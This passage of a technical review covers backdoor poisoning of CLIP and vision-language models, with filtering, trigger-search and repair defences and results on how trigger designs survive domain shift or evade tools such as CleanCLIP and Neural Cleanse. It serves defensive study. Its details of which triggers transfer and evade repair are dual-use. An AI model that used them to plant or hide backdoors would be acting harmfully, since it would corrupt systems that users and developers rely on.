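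|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | 1%, targeted | 12.5% success when it replaced captions every second epoch, with lower accuracy on some tasks |
| SafeCLIP | 0.05%, targeted | 0% success on a million pairs |
| SafeCLIP | 0.1%, targeted | 6.25% success on a million pairs |
| SafeCLIP | 0.5% | Could not separate most of the poisoned pairs after its warm-up |
| Cross-view method | 5% | 27–61% success |

SafeCLIP has no sharp limit on the poisoning rate it can handle. At 0.5%, it completely blocked a patch backdoor on COCO, but that dataset has only about 80,000 pairs, and without a defence the same kind of attack had succeeded only 31% of the time at a lower rate. Yang and colleagues give no result for a patch at 0.5% on a million pairs, which would include ten times as many poisoned pairs. They suggest that a small set of clean reference pairs would let SafeCLIP handle much higher rates.

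A filter can reduce heavy poisoning to a level that SafeCLIP can handle. If 1% of a million pairs are poisoned, and a filter removes 96% of those 10,000 pairs and 5% of the clean ones, 400 poisoned pairs remain, or about 0.04% of the data. That is enough to plant a patch backdoor in ordinary training, but SafeCLIP has worked at 0.05%. This assumes that SafeCLIP can detect the poisoned pairs that the filter missed. If both methods look for captions that don't fit their pictures, they may miss the same pairs, so it is better to combine SafeCLIP with a density or phrase-based filter than with a second check of caption similarity.

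Huang and colleagues suggest keeping the removed examples as the risky set instead of deleting them. The model could then learn what a regional festival looks like from pictures that were removed by mistake, without learning to link them to their captions. This wouldn't help with instruction tuning, where the model has to learn the answer that goes with each picture.

For a team training CLIP from scratch, augmentation is a sensible default because it adds little computation and can improve accuracy. SafeCLIP's extra 30% of training time is easier to justify when much of the data comes from unfamiliar sources. Most of these experiments used a ResNet-50 image encoder and at most three million pairs, so a team with hundreds of millions of pairs should first test its chosen method on a sample with a harmless planted trigger, comparing the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on clean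 data with the results of ordinary training. CleanCLIP is meant for repairing a finished model and can strengthen a backdoor if a developer uses it while training on poisoned data, so it is not a substitute at this stage.

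## Testing a trained model for triggers, including on unfamiliar data

A team that has filtered its data and trained carefully still needs to test the finished model, and for a downloaded model this may be the only check available. Testing is difficult mainly because the team doesn't know what the trigger looks like. It can run an automated search for one or try suspicious patterns from the training data. The choice of test pictures matters with both methods, because a backdoor learned from one style of picture may have little effect on another.

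### Searching for a trigger

Trigger search, the method that recovered the birthday-cake pattern from CLIP, can also help show whether a finished model has a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for image classifiers. For each class, the method looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier put any picture in that class. Making a classifier label any road sign as a stop sign usually requires changing a large area of the picture. If an attacker has trained the classifier to label any sign with a certain patch as a stop sign, changing an area the size of the patch is enough.

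The program then checks whether one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others. If $s_t$ is the size of the pattern for class $t$ and $\tilde s$ is the median size, the anomaly index is

$$A_t=\frac{\tilde s-s_t}{\mathrm{MAD}}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how far the sizes typically lie from the median. In a run on a poisoned traffic-sign classifier, the median size was 64.5 and the MAD was 13.2, but one class needed a pattern of only 16.1. That class's index was 3.7, well above the usual threshold of 2.

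This works because a classifier has a fixed list of outputs. CLIP can compare a picture with any caption, and a VLM can write any answer, so the developer has to choose which outputs to search for. Refusals, insults and the names of common objects are reasonable choices, but a search for triggers that produce "banana" won't find one that produces "aeroplane".

Text triggers are also hard to search for because a program can't change a word slightly and measure whether that helped, as it can with a pixel. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token triggers. TIJO, a 2023 method by Sur and colleagues, searches for the image and text parts of a trigger together, so it can find backdoors that need both.

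TIJO detected only about 30% of the backdoors planted with CBV, a clean-label attack. Guo and colleagues, who developed CBV, attribute this to its trigger, a computed pattern that covers the whole picture. Reconstructing a small patch requires finding a few hundred or a few thousand pixel values, while a pattern over the whole picture can have hundreds of thousands. A search that prefers small patterns is also biased against triggers this large.

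Neural Cleanse also missed CBV, with anomaly indices well below the threshold for both clean and poisoned samples. Guo and colleagues attribute this to their natural-looking poisoned training pictures, but Neural Cleanse examines the model and never uses those pictures, so the size of the trigger is a better explanation.

Some triggers have no fixed pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that existing searches assume the attacker adds the same pattern to each input, so they miss triggers such as a change of artistic style, which no single patch can reproduce. If such a search finds nothing, the developer has some evidence that no small fixed patch triggers the outputs they tested, but very little evidence against other kinds of trigger.

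### Scanning a text encoder

AMDET, a method from December 2025, looks for a side effect of the backdoor, so the tester doesn't have to choose an output. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined text encoders that respond to a trigger word by producing the embedding of an unrelated target. An encoder computes a vector for each token in a sentence. These vectors normally differ, but when the trigger was present they became very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8.

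The likely cause is the encoder's attention, which controls how much information each token takes from earlier ones. Much of the attention in a clean encoder goes to the marker at the start of the text, but in a backdoored encoder it shifts to the trigger, so all later tokens take in the same information.

AMDET inserts an adjustable vector $v$ after the start marker and looks for a value that has this effect. It minimises

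$$L(v)=-\mathrm{Sim}(v)+\lambda\cos\big(f(P_v),f(P)\big)+\gamma\cos\big(f(P_v),f_0(P_v)\big)$$

where $P$ is an ordinary text, $P_v$ is the same text with the vector inserted, $f$ is the encoder under test and $f_0$ is a trusted encoder. $\mathrm{Sim}(v)$ is the average similarity between the token vectors. A low loss means that the tokens have become alike, that the text has lost its original meaning, and that the trusted encoder doesn't behave the same way. Because $v$ can take any value and needn't correspond to a word, the search can proceed in small steps.

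The team found that OpenAI's official CLIP also has a vector with this effect, although nobody planted it. To separate natural backdoors from planted ones, AMDET measures how the loss changes around the vector. The loss should form a smooth bowl around a backdoor created by an attacker's training, but an irregular surface around a natural one. AMDET reports a backdoor only if at least 80% of its curvature measurements have the sign expected of a bowl.

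In a test on 3,600 encoders, half of them backdoored, AMDET found 89% of the backdoors on average, and 92% of the encoders it flagged were backdoored. For SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, it raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors. For CLIP, it found 91–92% of the backdoors, but about one in eight of the encoders it flagged was clean. A scan took between five and six minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

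Most of AMDET's alarms would probably be false in practice, because few downloaded encoders are likely to be backdoored. AMDET flagged about 13% of the clean models in the CLIP tests, assuming each test used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. At that rate, among 1,000 downloaded encoders of which ten were backdoored, it would flag about nine of the ten and 130 clean models. In another set of tests with the same thresholds, only 75.7% of the flagged models were backdoored. An alarm is therefore a reason to examine the encoder more closely, or to choose another if one is easily available.

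AMDET still found 96–97% of backdoors when attackers knew the method and trained their encoders to keep the token vectors apart. But all the attacks used a fixed text trigger that gives any text the same target meaning. AMDET doesn't look for image triggers, and it needs a trusted earlier version of the model. DECREE, a 2023 method by Feng and colleagues, searches for triggers in image encoders.

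### When the attacker's data look different

The last check in the triage procedure was to add a suspicious pattern to unrelated pictures. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading the result can be if the poisoned data and the test pictures come from different domains.

They assumed an attacker who publishes an instruction-tuning dataset without knowing what images users will show the model. The dataset paired pictures with descriptions, and the descriptions mentioned a banana whenever the example contained the trigger. They tuned OpenFlamingo, a VLM with a language model of about a billion parameters, mostly with 5% of the examples poisoned. They then tested it on photographs from two standard captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr30K, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained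 "banana".

To create domain shifts, the researchers used Stable Diffusion to redraw the training pictures in an expressionist style, with vivid colours and simple shapes, or in a "realism" style, with muted colours and fine detail. They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to shorten or lengthen the questions or the answers. This produced six shifted versions of the instruction set. They did not change the test photographs.

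They measured each shift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares two sets of numbers:

$$D=\max_s\,\lvert F_1(s)-F_2(s)\rvert$$

Here $F_1(s)$ is the share of original image-text pairs with a CLIP similarity of at most $s$, and $F_2(s)$ is the corresponding share of shifted pairs. If 30% of the original pairs but 90% of the shifted ones have a similarity below 0.15, $D$ is at least 0.6. Across the six shifts, $D$ ranged from 0.137 to 0.604. In the paper's ranking, changes to pictures are the largest, followed by changes to questions and then changes to answers.

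This is a limited measure of domain shift, because it depends only on how well pictures and texts match. If someone redrew all the pictures in blue and CLIP still matched them to their texts just as well, the statistic would hardly change.

### Which image triggers carried over

Six of the ten attacks used an image trigger. The table gives their ASRs on COCO photographs at 5% poisoning. The first column of numbers, for training on unaltered pictures, comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2024).

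| Trigger | Unaltered training pictures | Expressionist pictures | "Realism" pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise over the whole picture (Blended) | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Small patch of noise (BadNets) | 99.5% | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 90.5% | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| Slight bend (WaNet) | 70.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Pattern computed for each picture (InputAware) | 53.2% | 32.7% | 7.5% |
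| Computed patch and special words (DualKey) | 76.7% | 97.4% | 39.9% |

The blended trigger was almost unaffected, but the patch, which had nearly always worked, now failed in most cases. The models still described ordinary photographs fairly well, with CIDEr caption scores falling from 85–91 to 82–84, so the low attack success rates don't mean that training had failed.

The patch backdoor was still in the model. The paper's appendix, *Supplementary Material of “Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models”*, maps the picture regions that influenced the output. A model trained on expressionist pictures responded to the patch on other expressionist pictures. On ordinary photographs, the patch still drew some of the model's attention, but other parts of the picture drew more. A developer who tested this model only on photographs would see an ASR of 7.7% and might wrongly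 rule out the patch as a trigger.

Most triggers transferred worse from the "realism" pictures than from the expressionist ones. Liang and colleagues attribute this to a greater mismatch with the original pictures. But if the changes to pictures were the largest of the six shifts, as they say, the two styles have KS statistics of 0.597 and 0.604, which are too close to explain the difference. Most people also wouldn't guess that muted, detailed pictures are further from photographs than expressionist ones are, so a developer can't rely on visual likeness when choosing test pictures.

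A smaller test used ordinary disturbances instead of artistic styles. With added noise, motion blur, altered brightness or snow, the blended trigger scored 0.95–1.00, where 1 is complete success. The low-frequency trigger scored 0.50 with motion blur but 0.14 or less with the others. InputAware scored 0.22–0.24 with all four.

### Changed questions and answers

Most text triggers kept working when the attacker's training questions were longer or shorter than the users' questions. On Flickr30K, triggers made of an odd sentence, a few nonsense words or a string of rare symbols all succeeded at least 96.9% of the time. The exception was StyleBkd, which rewrites the question in the style of Shakespeare. It succeeded 13.4% of the time after training on longer questions and 23.5% after training on shorter ones. Its trigger is a way of wording a question, so changing the wording also affects the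 trigger.

Changing the answers mostly helped the attacks. On Flickr30K, WaNet's success rate rose from 81.3% to 97.2% with longer answers and 96.3% with shorter ones. InputAware's rose from 48.4% to 78.8% with longer answers but fell to 26.1% with shorter ones, although shorter answers helped it on COCO. StyleBkd again did badly, at 0.5% with longer answers and 5.0% with shorter ones.

A developer who can test only a few conditions should therefore vary the style of the test pictures first. Rewording the questions is also worth trying for text triggers, but it will usually have little effect unless the trigger is itself a style of writing.

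### Why some triggers carry over

Liang and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that triggers transfer better if they are distinctive and don't depend on the data or the model. Blended adds the same noise to every picture, while WaNet warps the picture itself, so its effect on a photograph differs from its effect on an expressionist painting. Distinctiveness also seems to matter for text. When poison made up 0.5% of the unshifted data, six rare symbols gave an ASR above 99%, while the same number of letters in nonsense words gave 4.8%.

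Independence from the data and the model can't be the whole explanation, because the BadNets patch was independent of both and failed, while the symbol trigger succeeded even though it was computed from a model's internal calculations. The paper explains both results by saying that the symbols were distinctive enough and the patch wasn't. This is plausible, but nearly circular without a separate measure of distinctiveness. The patch's size, only 16 × 16 pixels, may also matter, as size did in the *BackdoorVLM* tests.

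The other proposed cause is competition between the trigger and the rest of the picture. Suppose the trigger adds $a$ to the model's score for "banana" and the real content adds $b$ to the score for a correct answer. If these are the only two choices, the probability of "banana" is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

In an illustrative case with $a=5$ and $b=2$, this is 95%. If an unfamiliar background lowers $a$ to 3 and clearer objects raise $b$ to 4, it drops to 27%. So moderate changes can turn a reliable backdoor into one that seldom works, even though the model still responds to the trigger.

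The maps of the patch on ordinary photographs fit this account. To test it further, Liang and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well pictures and texts matched before and after the answers changed. For InputAware, DualKey and WaNet, the match fell more for clean examples than for poisoned ones, which they take as a growing preference for the trigger. For StyleBkd, which failed, it fell more for poisoned examples. Four attacks are too few to establish a cause, and the backdoor's success may have caused the change in the scores. A more direct test would be to gradually blur everything in the picture except the trigger and check whether the ASR rises.

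### What the ASR-G score measures

The paper summarises transfer in a single score, ASR-G, for which it prints this formula:

$$\text{ASR-G}=\min\left[1+\frac{A_k-A_t}{\max(A_k,A_t)},\ 1\right]$$

According to the text, $A_k$ is the attack success rate on the attacker's data and $A_t$ is the rate on the user's. Taken literally, the formula wrongly gives the best possible score to a backdoor that doesn't transfer at all. If the backdoor works 100% of the time on the attacker's data and never on the user's, the fraction is 1, the sum is 2, and the cap reduces it to 1.

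The 2024 version helps to explain the mistake. There, the score compares two models that the team tested on the same photographs. Let $A_s$ be the ASR after training on shifted data and $A_o$ the ASR after training on unshifted data. With these in place of $A_k$ and $A_t$, the formula becomes

$$\text{ASR-G}=\min\left(\frac{A_s}{A_o},\ 1\right)$$

For the patch trigger and expressionist pictures, this gives 7.68/99.52, or 0.08, as in the paper. The same calculation reproduces 22 of the 24 scores for shifted pictures. The other two, both for the low-frequency trigger after expressionist training, are printed as 0.73 but should be 0.57 and 0.63. The printed values match only if we divide by WaNet's unshifted ASR, so someone probably copied from the wrong row.

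The supplementary material doesn't repeat the formula, but its scores also fit the ratio. For example, with shorter answers, InputAware has an ASR of 26.1% on Flickr30K and a score of 0.54, which is 26.1 divided by 48.4. StyleBkd's score of 0.01 for longer questions looks like another misprint. Its score of 0.93 for shorter questions implies an unshifted ASR of about 25%, and dividing its ASR of 13.4% for longer questions by that gives 0.53.

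Even the corrected score is a poor guide to danger, because it measures only how much of an attack's success rate remains when conditions change. InputAware scores 0.61 on COCO after expressionist training, higher than DualKey's 0.52 after "realism" training, but DualKey succeeds more often (39.9% against 32.7%). An attack that succeeded 1% of the time under both conditions would score 1. A developer should record the ASR for every condition and use ratios only to explain the differences.

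### An attack designed to transfer

Liang and colleagues based an attack, MABA, on the two proposed causes. It puts yellow ovals over the parts of a picture that matter most for the correct answer. The ovals are the same for every picture, and they partly hide the content that would compete with the ovals. A version called MABA* also puts rare symbols around important words in the question.

They tested it on the VLMs OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2. The table gives the ASR-G scores and the average printed in the paper. The two style headings appear to be swapped in the original, so the table labels the styles A and B.

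| Attack | OpenFlamingo, A / B | Otter, A / B | BLIP-2, A / B | Printed average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| BadNets | 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.01 | 0.318 | 0.267 |
| MABA | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.682 | 0.612 |
| DualKey | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.00 / 0.56 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.638 | 0.538 |
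| MABA* | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.834 | 0.720 |

According to the paper's abstract, MABA raises the "attack success rate of generalization" (ASR-G) by 36.4%. This is a gain of 36.4 points, from 0.318 to 0.682, in ASR-G, not in ASR. An earlier version described the same change as a relative improvement of 114.5%. For four of the five attacks, the printed mean doesn't match the average of the individual scores. Recalculating from those scores gives a gain of 34.5 points, so the claim is roughly right in size.

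The average ranking also reverses in one style on BLIP-2, where MABA scored 0.21 and BadNets scored 0.94. The 0.94 may be another misprint, since every other attack except Blended scored 0.26 or less on BLIP-2. If it is correct, the BadNets patch transfers very differently between models. Plain blended noise scored higher than MABA in every case, although the paper notes that noise over the whole picture is harder to hide.

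The attacks may have worked poorly on BLIP-2 because tuning changed fewer of its parameters, which leaves less room for a backdoor. In a follow-up test on LLaVA, the researchers let training change only about 3 million parameters, compared with about a billion in OpenFlamingo, and no attack exceeded 3.2%. They recommend limiting the number of trainable parameters as a defence. This may help developers who need only small adjustments, but other researchers have planted backdoors in LLaVA when training changed more of it, so the result doesn't show that LLaVA itself is safe.

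### A little familiar data can bring a trigger back

The failure of the patch after training on redrawn pictures might suggest that poison from an unusual source is harmless. The team's mixing experiment shows why that is a dangerous assumption. They combined redrawn and original data in different proportions and tested the resulting models on COCO photographs:

| Share of original data | Patch, expressionist | Patch, "realism" | Low-frequency pattern, "realism" | Bend, "realism" |
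|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.7% | 14.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 87.6% | 44.5% | 66.9% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 92.6% | 86.0% | 76.7% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 98.6% | 91.3% | 82.3% | 6.3% |
| 40% | 99.2% | 93.8% | 91.7% | 67.1% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 90.5% | 88.3% |

With 10% original data, the patch worked almost as well as if the attacker had known the users' domain. Even 2% raised its ASR from 7.7% to 87.6% in the expressionist mixture. The bend needed much more original data than the patch did.

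The paper doesn't report how the poison was divided between the two kinds of picture. If it was spread evenly, poisoned originals made up 0.5% of the mixture with 10% original data. In the earlier test without redrawn pictures, the patch had an ASR of only 24.1% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. So the poisoned redrawn pictures probably accounted for much of the attack's success, and the originals helped the model apply the same rule to photographs.

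Some of these figures may be quite noisy. As the share of "realism" pictures rose from 80% to 90%, 98% and 100%, DualKey's ASR went from 91.2% to 60.0%, 1.2% and 39.9%. No simple effect of the mixture would produce that sequence, so chance differences between training runs are a more likely cause. The return of the patch is more believable because it appeared in both styles and on both test collections.

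Most developers combine instruction sets from several sources, so they would supply the familiar data themselves. Suppose a team is offered a set of poisoned cartoons, trains a trial model on them alone, and finds that a suspicious patch has no effect on photographs. If the team then adds the cartoons to its usual data, the patch may work on photographs in the final model. The decisive test must therefore use the model trained on the complete mixture.

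Liang and colleagues also tried a larger, more realistic mixture of 350,000 examples drawn from public collections and their own shifted sets. At a poisoning rate of 0.2% (700 examples), the ASRs on COCO were 99.98% for MABA*, 99.5% for Blended, 95.3% for MABA, 81.3% for the patch and 76.5% for the low-frequency trigger. The paper's claim of 97% success at this rate holds for only two of these five attacks. At 0.5% (1,750 examples), the patch and MABA also reached 97.5%.

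An attacker who controls training can also plan for a mismatch between their data and the victim's. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) presents VLOOD, an attack that uses such out-of-distribution data to plant backdoors in VLMs, without access to the original training data. It works on image captioning and on questions about pictures. Because it relies on a specially designed training loss, it mainly threatens people who download finished models. They can't assume that an attacker needed the private data behind a model to plant a backdoor in it.

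### A test grid

A developer can organise these tests in a grid, with a row for each candidate trigger and a column for each kind of input. The candidates should include patterns from a trigger search, repeated patterns from the data review and any trigger that a supplier or another user has reported. The first figure in each cell is the share of inputs containing the candidate trigger that produce the suspected output. The second is the share that produce it when the inputs contain a harmless pattern or word of the same size instead. The figures in the first row are illustrative.

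| Candidate trigger | Style of the suspect source | Ordinary photographs | Pictures from the intended use | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95% / 1% | 8% / 1% | 40% / 1% | 94% / 1% |
| Faint pattern over the whole picture | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
| Bend or filter | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
| Rare word or symbols | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
| Patch and word together | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
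| Ordinary object | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |

If a candidate's source is unknown, the first column should be split into one column for each main source of training data. The last column should use pictures in the style that gave the highest ASR, so that any drop in ASR there is due to the wording alone.

About 300 triggered inputs per cell are enough to start. If none of the 300 produces the attacker's output, the true rate for that kind of input is probably below 1%. Testing all 24 cells in the table above would take 7,200 triggered answers and as many controls, which is a small job compared with training.

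The highest cell in a row matters more than the average. If a patch works 96% of the time in one style and 1% of the time in each of four others, its average is 20%, but anyone who can choose the style of the picture has a reliable attack. Someone also needs to read a sample of the answers, because a program that counts the word "banana" will miss a trigger that makes the model refuse to answer.

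A row of low scores is evidence against one candidate trigger on the inputs tested. It doesn't show that the model is safe, because the attacker's real trigger may not be in the grid. Changing a patch's colour or size, or pairing it with a particular word, makes it a different candidate. The scores apply only to the version of the model tested, so any further training on new data is a reason to run the grid again.

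A developer can use a planted control to check how strongly low scores suggest that a model has no triggers. The developer adds a harmless patch to a few hundred examples from one source, trains a trial copy on the full mixture and runs the same grid on it. If the planted patch works only on pictures in that source's style, low scores on ordinary photographs are weak evidence that the source contains no other patches. If the planted patch doesn't work anywhere, the developer should plant more examples before drawing conclusions from the grid.

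## Repairing a poisoned model and screening its inputs

A developer who finds a backdoor in a finished model can change the weights so that the trigger stops working, screen incoming images and questions for the trigger, or retrain the model from scratch. Few teams can afford to repeat training on 400 million pairs, so most research has focused on repairing models by fine-tuning.

### How CleanCLIP works

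CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues published in 2023, was the first repair method designed for CLIP. It has three steps:

1. The developer collects clean image-caption pairs, 100,000 in the main tests.
2. A program makes an altered copy of each picture and each caption, using the same kinds of augmentation as RoCLIP.
3. The model trains on CLIP's usual loss plus a second loss that compares pictures only with pictures and captions only with captions.

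The total is $\lambda_1L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{SS}}$, where the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are usually both 1. For the pictures, the second loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_i,\tilde I_i\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_i,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau}}$$

and a matching term covers the captions. $I_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$, $\tilde I_i$ is the embedding of its altered copy, and the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity. The loss is low when the encoder can pick out each picture's own copy from all the copies in the batch.

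To do this, the encoder has to represent what each picture shows without using captions. A backdoor instead makes the encoder ignore the church and respond to the patch. In a test with a faint blended trigger, CleanCLIP raised the average similarity between a picture and its triggered copy from 0.19 to about 0.72, close to the 0.8 of a clean model.

Bansal and colleagues also tried each loss separately on models trained from scratch with 1,500 poisoned pairs among three million:

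| Fine-tuning loss | ASR, patch | ASR, blended | ASR, warp | ASR, clean-label patch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.6% | 18–19% |
| CLIP's loss | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.1% | 18% |
| Second loss | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 11–13% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 18–19% |

The second loss removes the backdoor but also damages the match between pictures and text, which CLIP needs for all its tasks. CLIP's own loss preserves that match but leaves some of the backdoor in place.

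The amount of clean data matters most for patches. The patch still succeeded 53% of the time with 10,000 clean pairs and 50% with 50,000. On OpenAI's much stronger public model, CleanCLIP used 250,000 pairs to lower a patch attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. A 17% success rate would still be useful to an attacker who can try several pictures.

A developer who needs only a classifier can also train the whole image encoder on labelled pictures. After Bansal and colleagues did this with 50,000 ImageNet pictures, none of the four attacks succeeded more than 0.2% of the time. The resulting model recognises only the classes in its training labels, so this doesn't help with free-text image search.

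### What defeated CleanCLIP

Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP attack uses a patch that a clean CLIP already treats as similar to the target. In their tests, the attack still succeeded 89.6% of the time after CleanCLIP. Later studies also found that CleanCLIP does not reliably remove BadCLIP, but their measurements of the remaining ASR differ widely. On ViT-B/32, a common CLIP image encoder, *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) reports 19.6%, while *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports 89.7%.

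The type of encoder doesn't explain the disagreement. Singh and colleagues found that more of the attack survived on ResNet-50 (40.1%) than on ViT-B/32. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *GARD*, with 20.0% surviving on ResNet-50 and 77.5% on ViT-B/32. Each team prepared its models and ran the repair somewhat differently, and nobody has isolated which difference matters. A repair's success in one paper is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another team's model.

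A BadCLIP attacker needs access to a model to compute the patch. Singh and colleagues showed that much simpler triggers also survive repair. They replaced the random noise in two standard attacks with coloured stripes, pale triangles or the word "Watermarked", then repaired ResNet-50 models with 250,000 clean pairs. The last column shows PAR, their own repair method.

| Trigger | ASR, no repair | ASR, CleanCLIP | ASR, PAR |
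|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of noise | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Faint noise over the picture | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes over the picture | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Pale triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| "Watermarked" | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% |

They argue that CleanCLIP works best when its alterations resemble the trigger. Strong distortions look somewhat like random noise, so the encoder learns to ignore both, but few of these distortions look like stripes. Adding stripes to the list of alterations removed the faint stripes but didn't help with the watermark. Even a much larger weight on the second loss barely changed the ASR for the striped patch. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't know which alterations to add.

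Verma, Bhatt and colleagues also found, in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (2023), that CleanCLIP failed, even after extensive tuning, on models originally trained with both CLIP's loss and a loss within each modality. Such a model has probably already learned to minimize both losses while still responding to the trigger, so more training on the same losses changes little. Consistent with this, when Bansal and colleagues trained on poisoned data with both losses from the start, three of four attacks still succeeded 88–99% of the time.

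### Moving the model away from its poisoned state

PAR, short for "Perturb and Recover", doesn't use strong alterations. It pushes the model's embeddings away from those of the poisoned model while CLIP's loss keeps matching pictures and captions together. For the image encoder, the distance from the poisoned model is

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\phi(x_i)-\phi_P(x_i)\rVert^2=2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(\phi(x_i),\phi_P(x_i)\big)$$

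where $\phi$ is the encoder under repair and $\phi_P$ is a fixed copy of the poisoned one. PAR measures the text encoder in the same way. Training rewards a larger distance until $S$ passes a threshold, which Singh and colleagues set at 2.15. That corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about −0.08, so the new embeddings end up roughly at right angles to the old ones. From then on, the model trains almost entirely on CLIP's loss and regains most of its accuracy.

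Distance alone doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. If both encoders applied the same 95-degree rotation to all their embeddings, $S$ would pass the threshold, but every similarity between a picture and a caption would stay the same, including the one between the patch and "banana". The experiments show that training usually changes the embeddings in some other way, since PAR left a lower ASR than CleanCLIP for every trigger in the table. But the ASR for a striped patch was still 42.4%, so much of that backdoor remained. A higher threshold removes more of the backdoor but also lowers accuracy more.

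The rotation also means that anyone who uses the repaired encoder inside a VLM will probably need to retrain the projector, which was trained on the old features.

### Tuning a few added vectors

Repulsive visual prompt tuning (RVPT) leaves all of CLIP's weights as they are. It adds 50 adjustable vectors, called prompts, to the input of each of the encoder's later layers, and trains only these, which amount to 0.27% of the model's parameters. The loss has two parts. One rewards correct classification of labelled pictures, and the other rewards features that differ from those of the original poisoned encoder:

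$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\alpha\cdot\text{(average similarity to the original features)}$$

Zhang and colleagues reason that the model then keeps only the features that are useful for the task. A trigger doesn't help classify clean pictures, so the second part of the loss trains the model to ignore it. Prompt tuning without that part did not remove the backdoor.

RVPT needs only 16 labelled pictures per class, or 16,000 for ImageNet. It lowered the attack success rate from 99.8% to 2.8% for BadCLIP and from 82.7% to 0.05% for a plain patch, with almost no change in clean accuracy. One picture per class was enough to stop the plain patch, and eight per class brought BadCLIP's rate below 5%.

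Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a model recognises the real content of a triggered picture. Other papers seldom report this, although a model can stop outputting "banana" and still be wrong. After they put a new classifier on a frozen poisoned encoder, it produced the attacker's answer for only 3% of pictures with the plain patch, but it classified just 28% of them correctly. With RVPT, the model classified 59% correctly, about the same as a clean CLIP.

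In a test on LLaVA-1.5 with a poisoned CLIP encoder, the target word appeared in 95.1% of captions for triggered pictures. RVPT reduced this to zero and CleanCLIP to 23.0%. Both defences worsened captions for ordinary pictures, and RVPT lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 6.2 to 4.5. RVPT learns to keep the information that matters for one labelled task and discards the rest, much of which a captioning model needs.

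### Reconstructing the trigger

InverTune first works out what the attacker probably did and then removes it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InverTune*, describe three stages:

1. The program computes one universal perturbation that makes the model misclassify as many pictures as possible. In a poisoned model, most of the errors tend to fall into the attacker's target class. When the target was "mushroom", the share of pictures in that class rose by 97 percentage points, and no other class rose by more than about two.
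2. It searches for a small pattern that makes any picture match the suspected target. This is similar to the search in Neural Cleanse, but it has to examine only one target.
3. It finds the neurons that respond most differently to pictures with and without the pattern, and trains only those neurons to respond alike. A second term in the loss keeps the similarities between clean pictures and text close to their old values.

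The first two stages used 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures, and the third needed only 64. When Sun and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, BadCLIP's ASR fell from 98.4% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. The second stage is essential, because BadCLIP still succeeded 54.3% of the time when they trained the neurons with the universal perturbation instead of a reconstructed trigger.

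InverTune's weak point is identifying the attacker's target. Wang and colleagues tested it on BadVision, Liu and Zhang's attack that made LLaVA identify a bus as the Mona Lisa. BadVision's trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, but in their test InverTune's first stage searched for a patch. It picked "maraca" as the target instead of "mushroom", and the backdoor still succeeded 55.7% of the time.

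A test in which BadCLIP's trigger covered the whole picture confirmed the cause. InverTune now identified the target as "screen" instead of "banana" and left an ASR of 72.6%. When it was given the correct target, the ASR fell to 3.5%. InverTune could therefore work much better if someone who already suspects a particular output, perhaps from strange answers in use, supplies it as the target.

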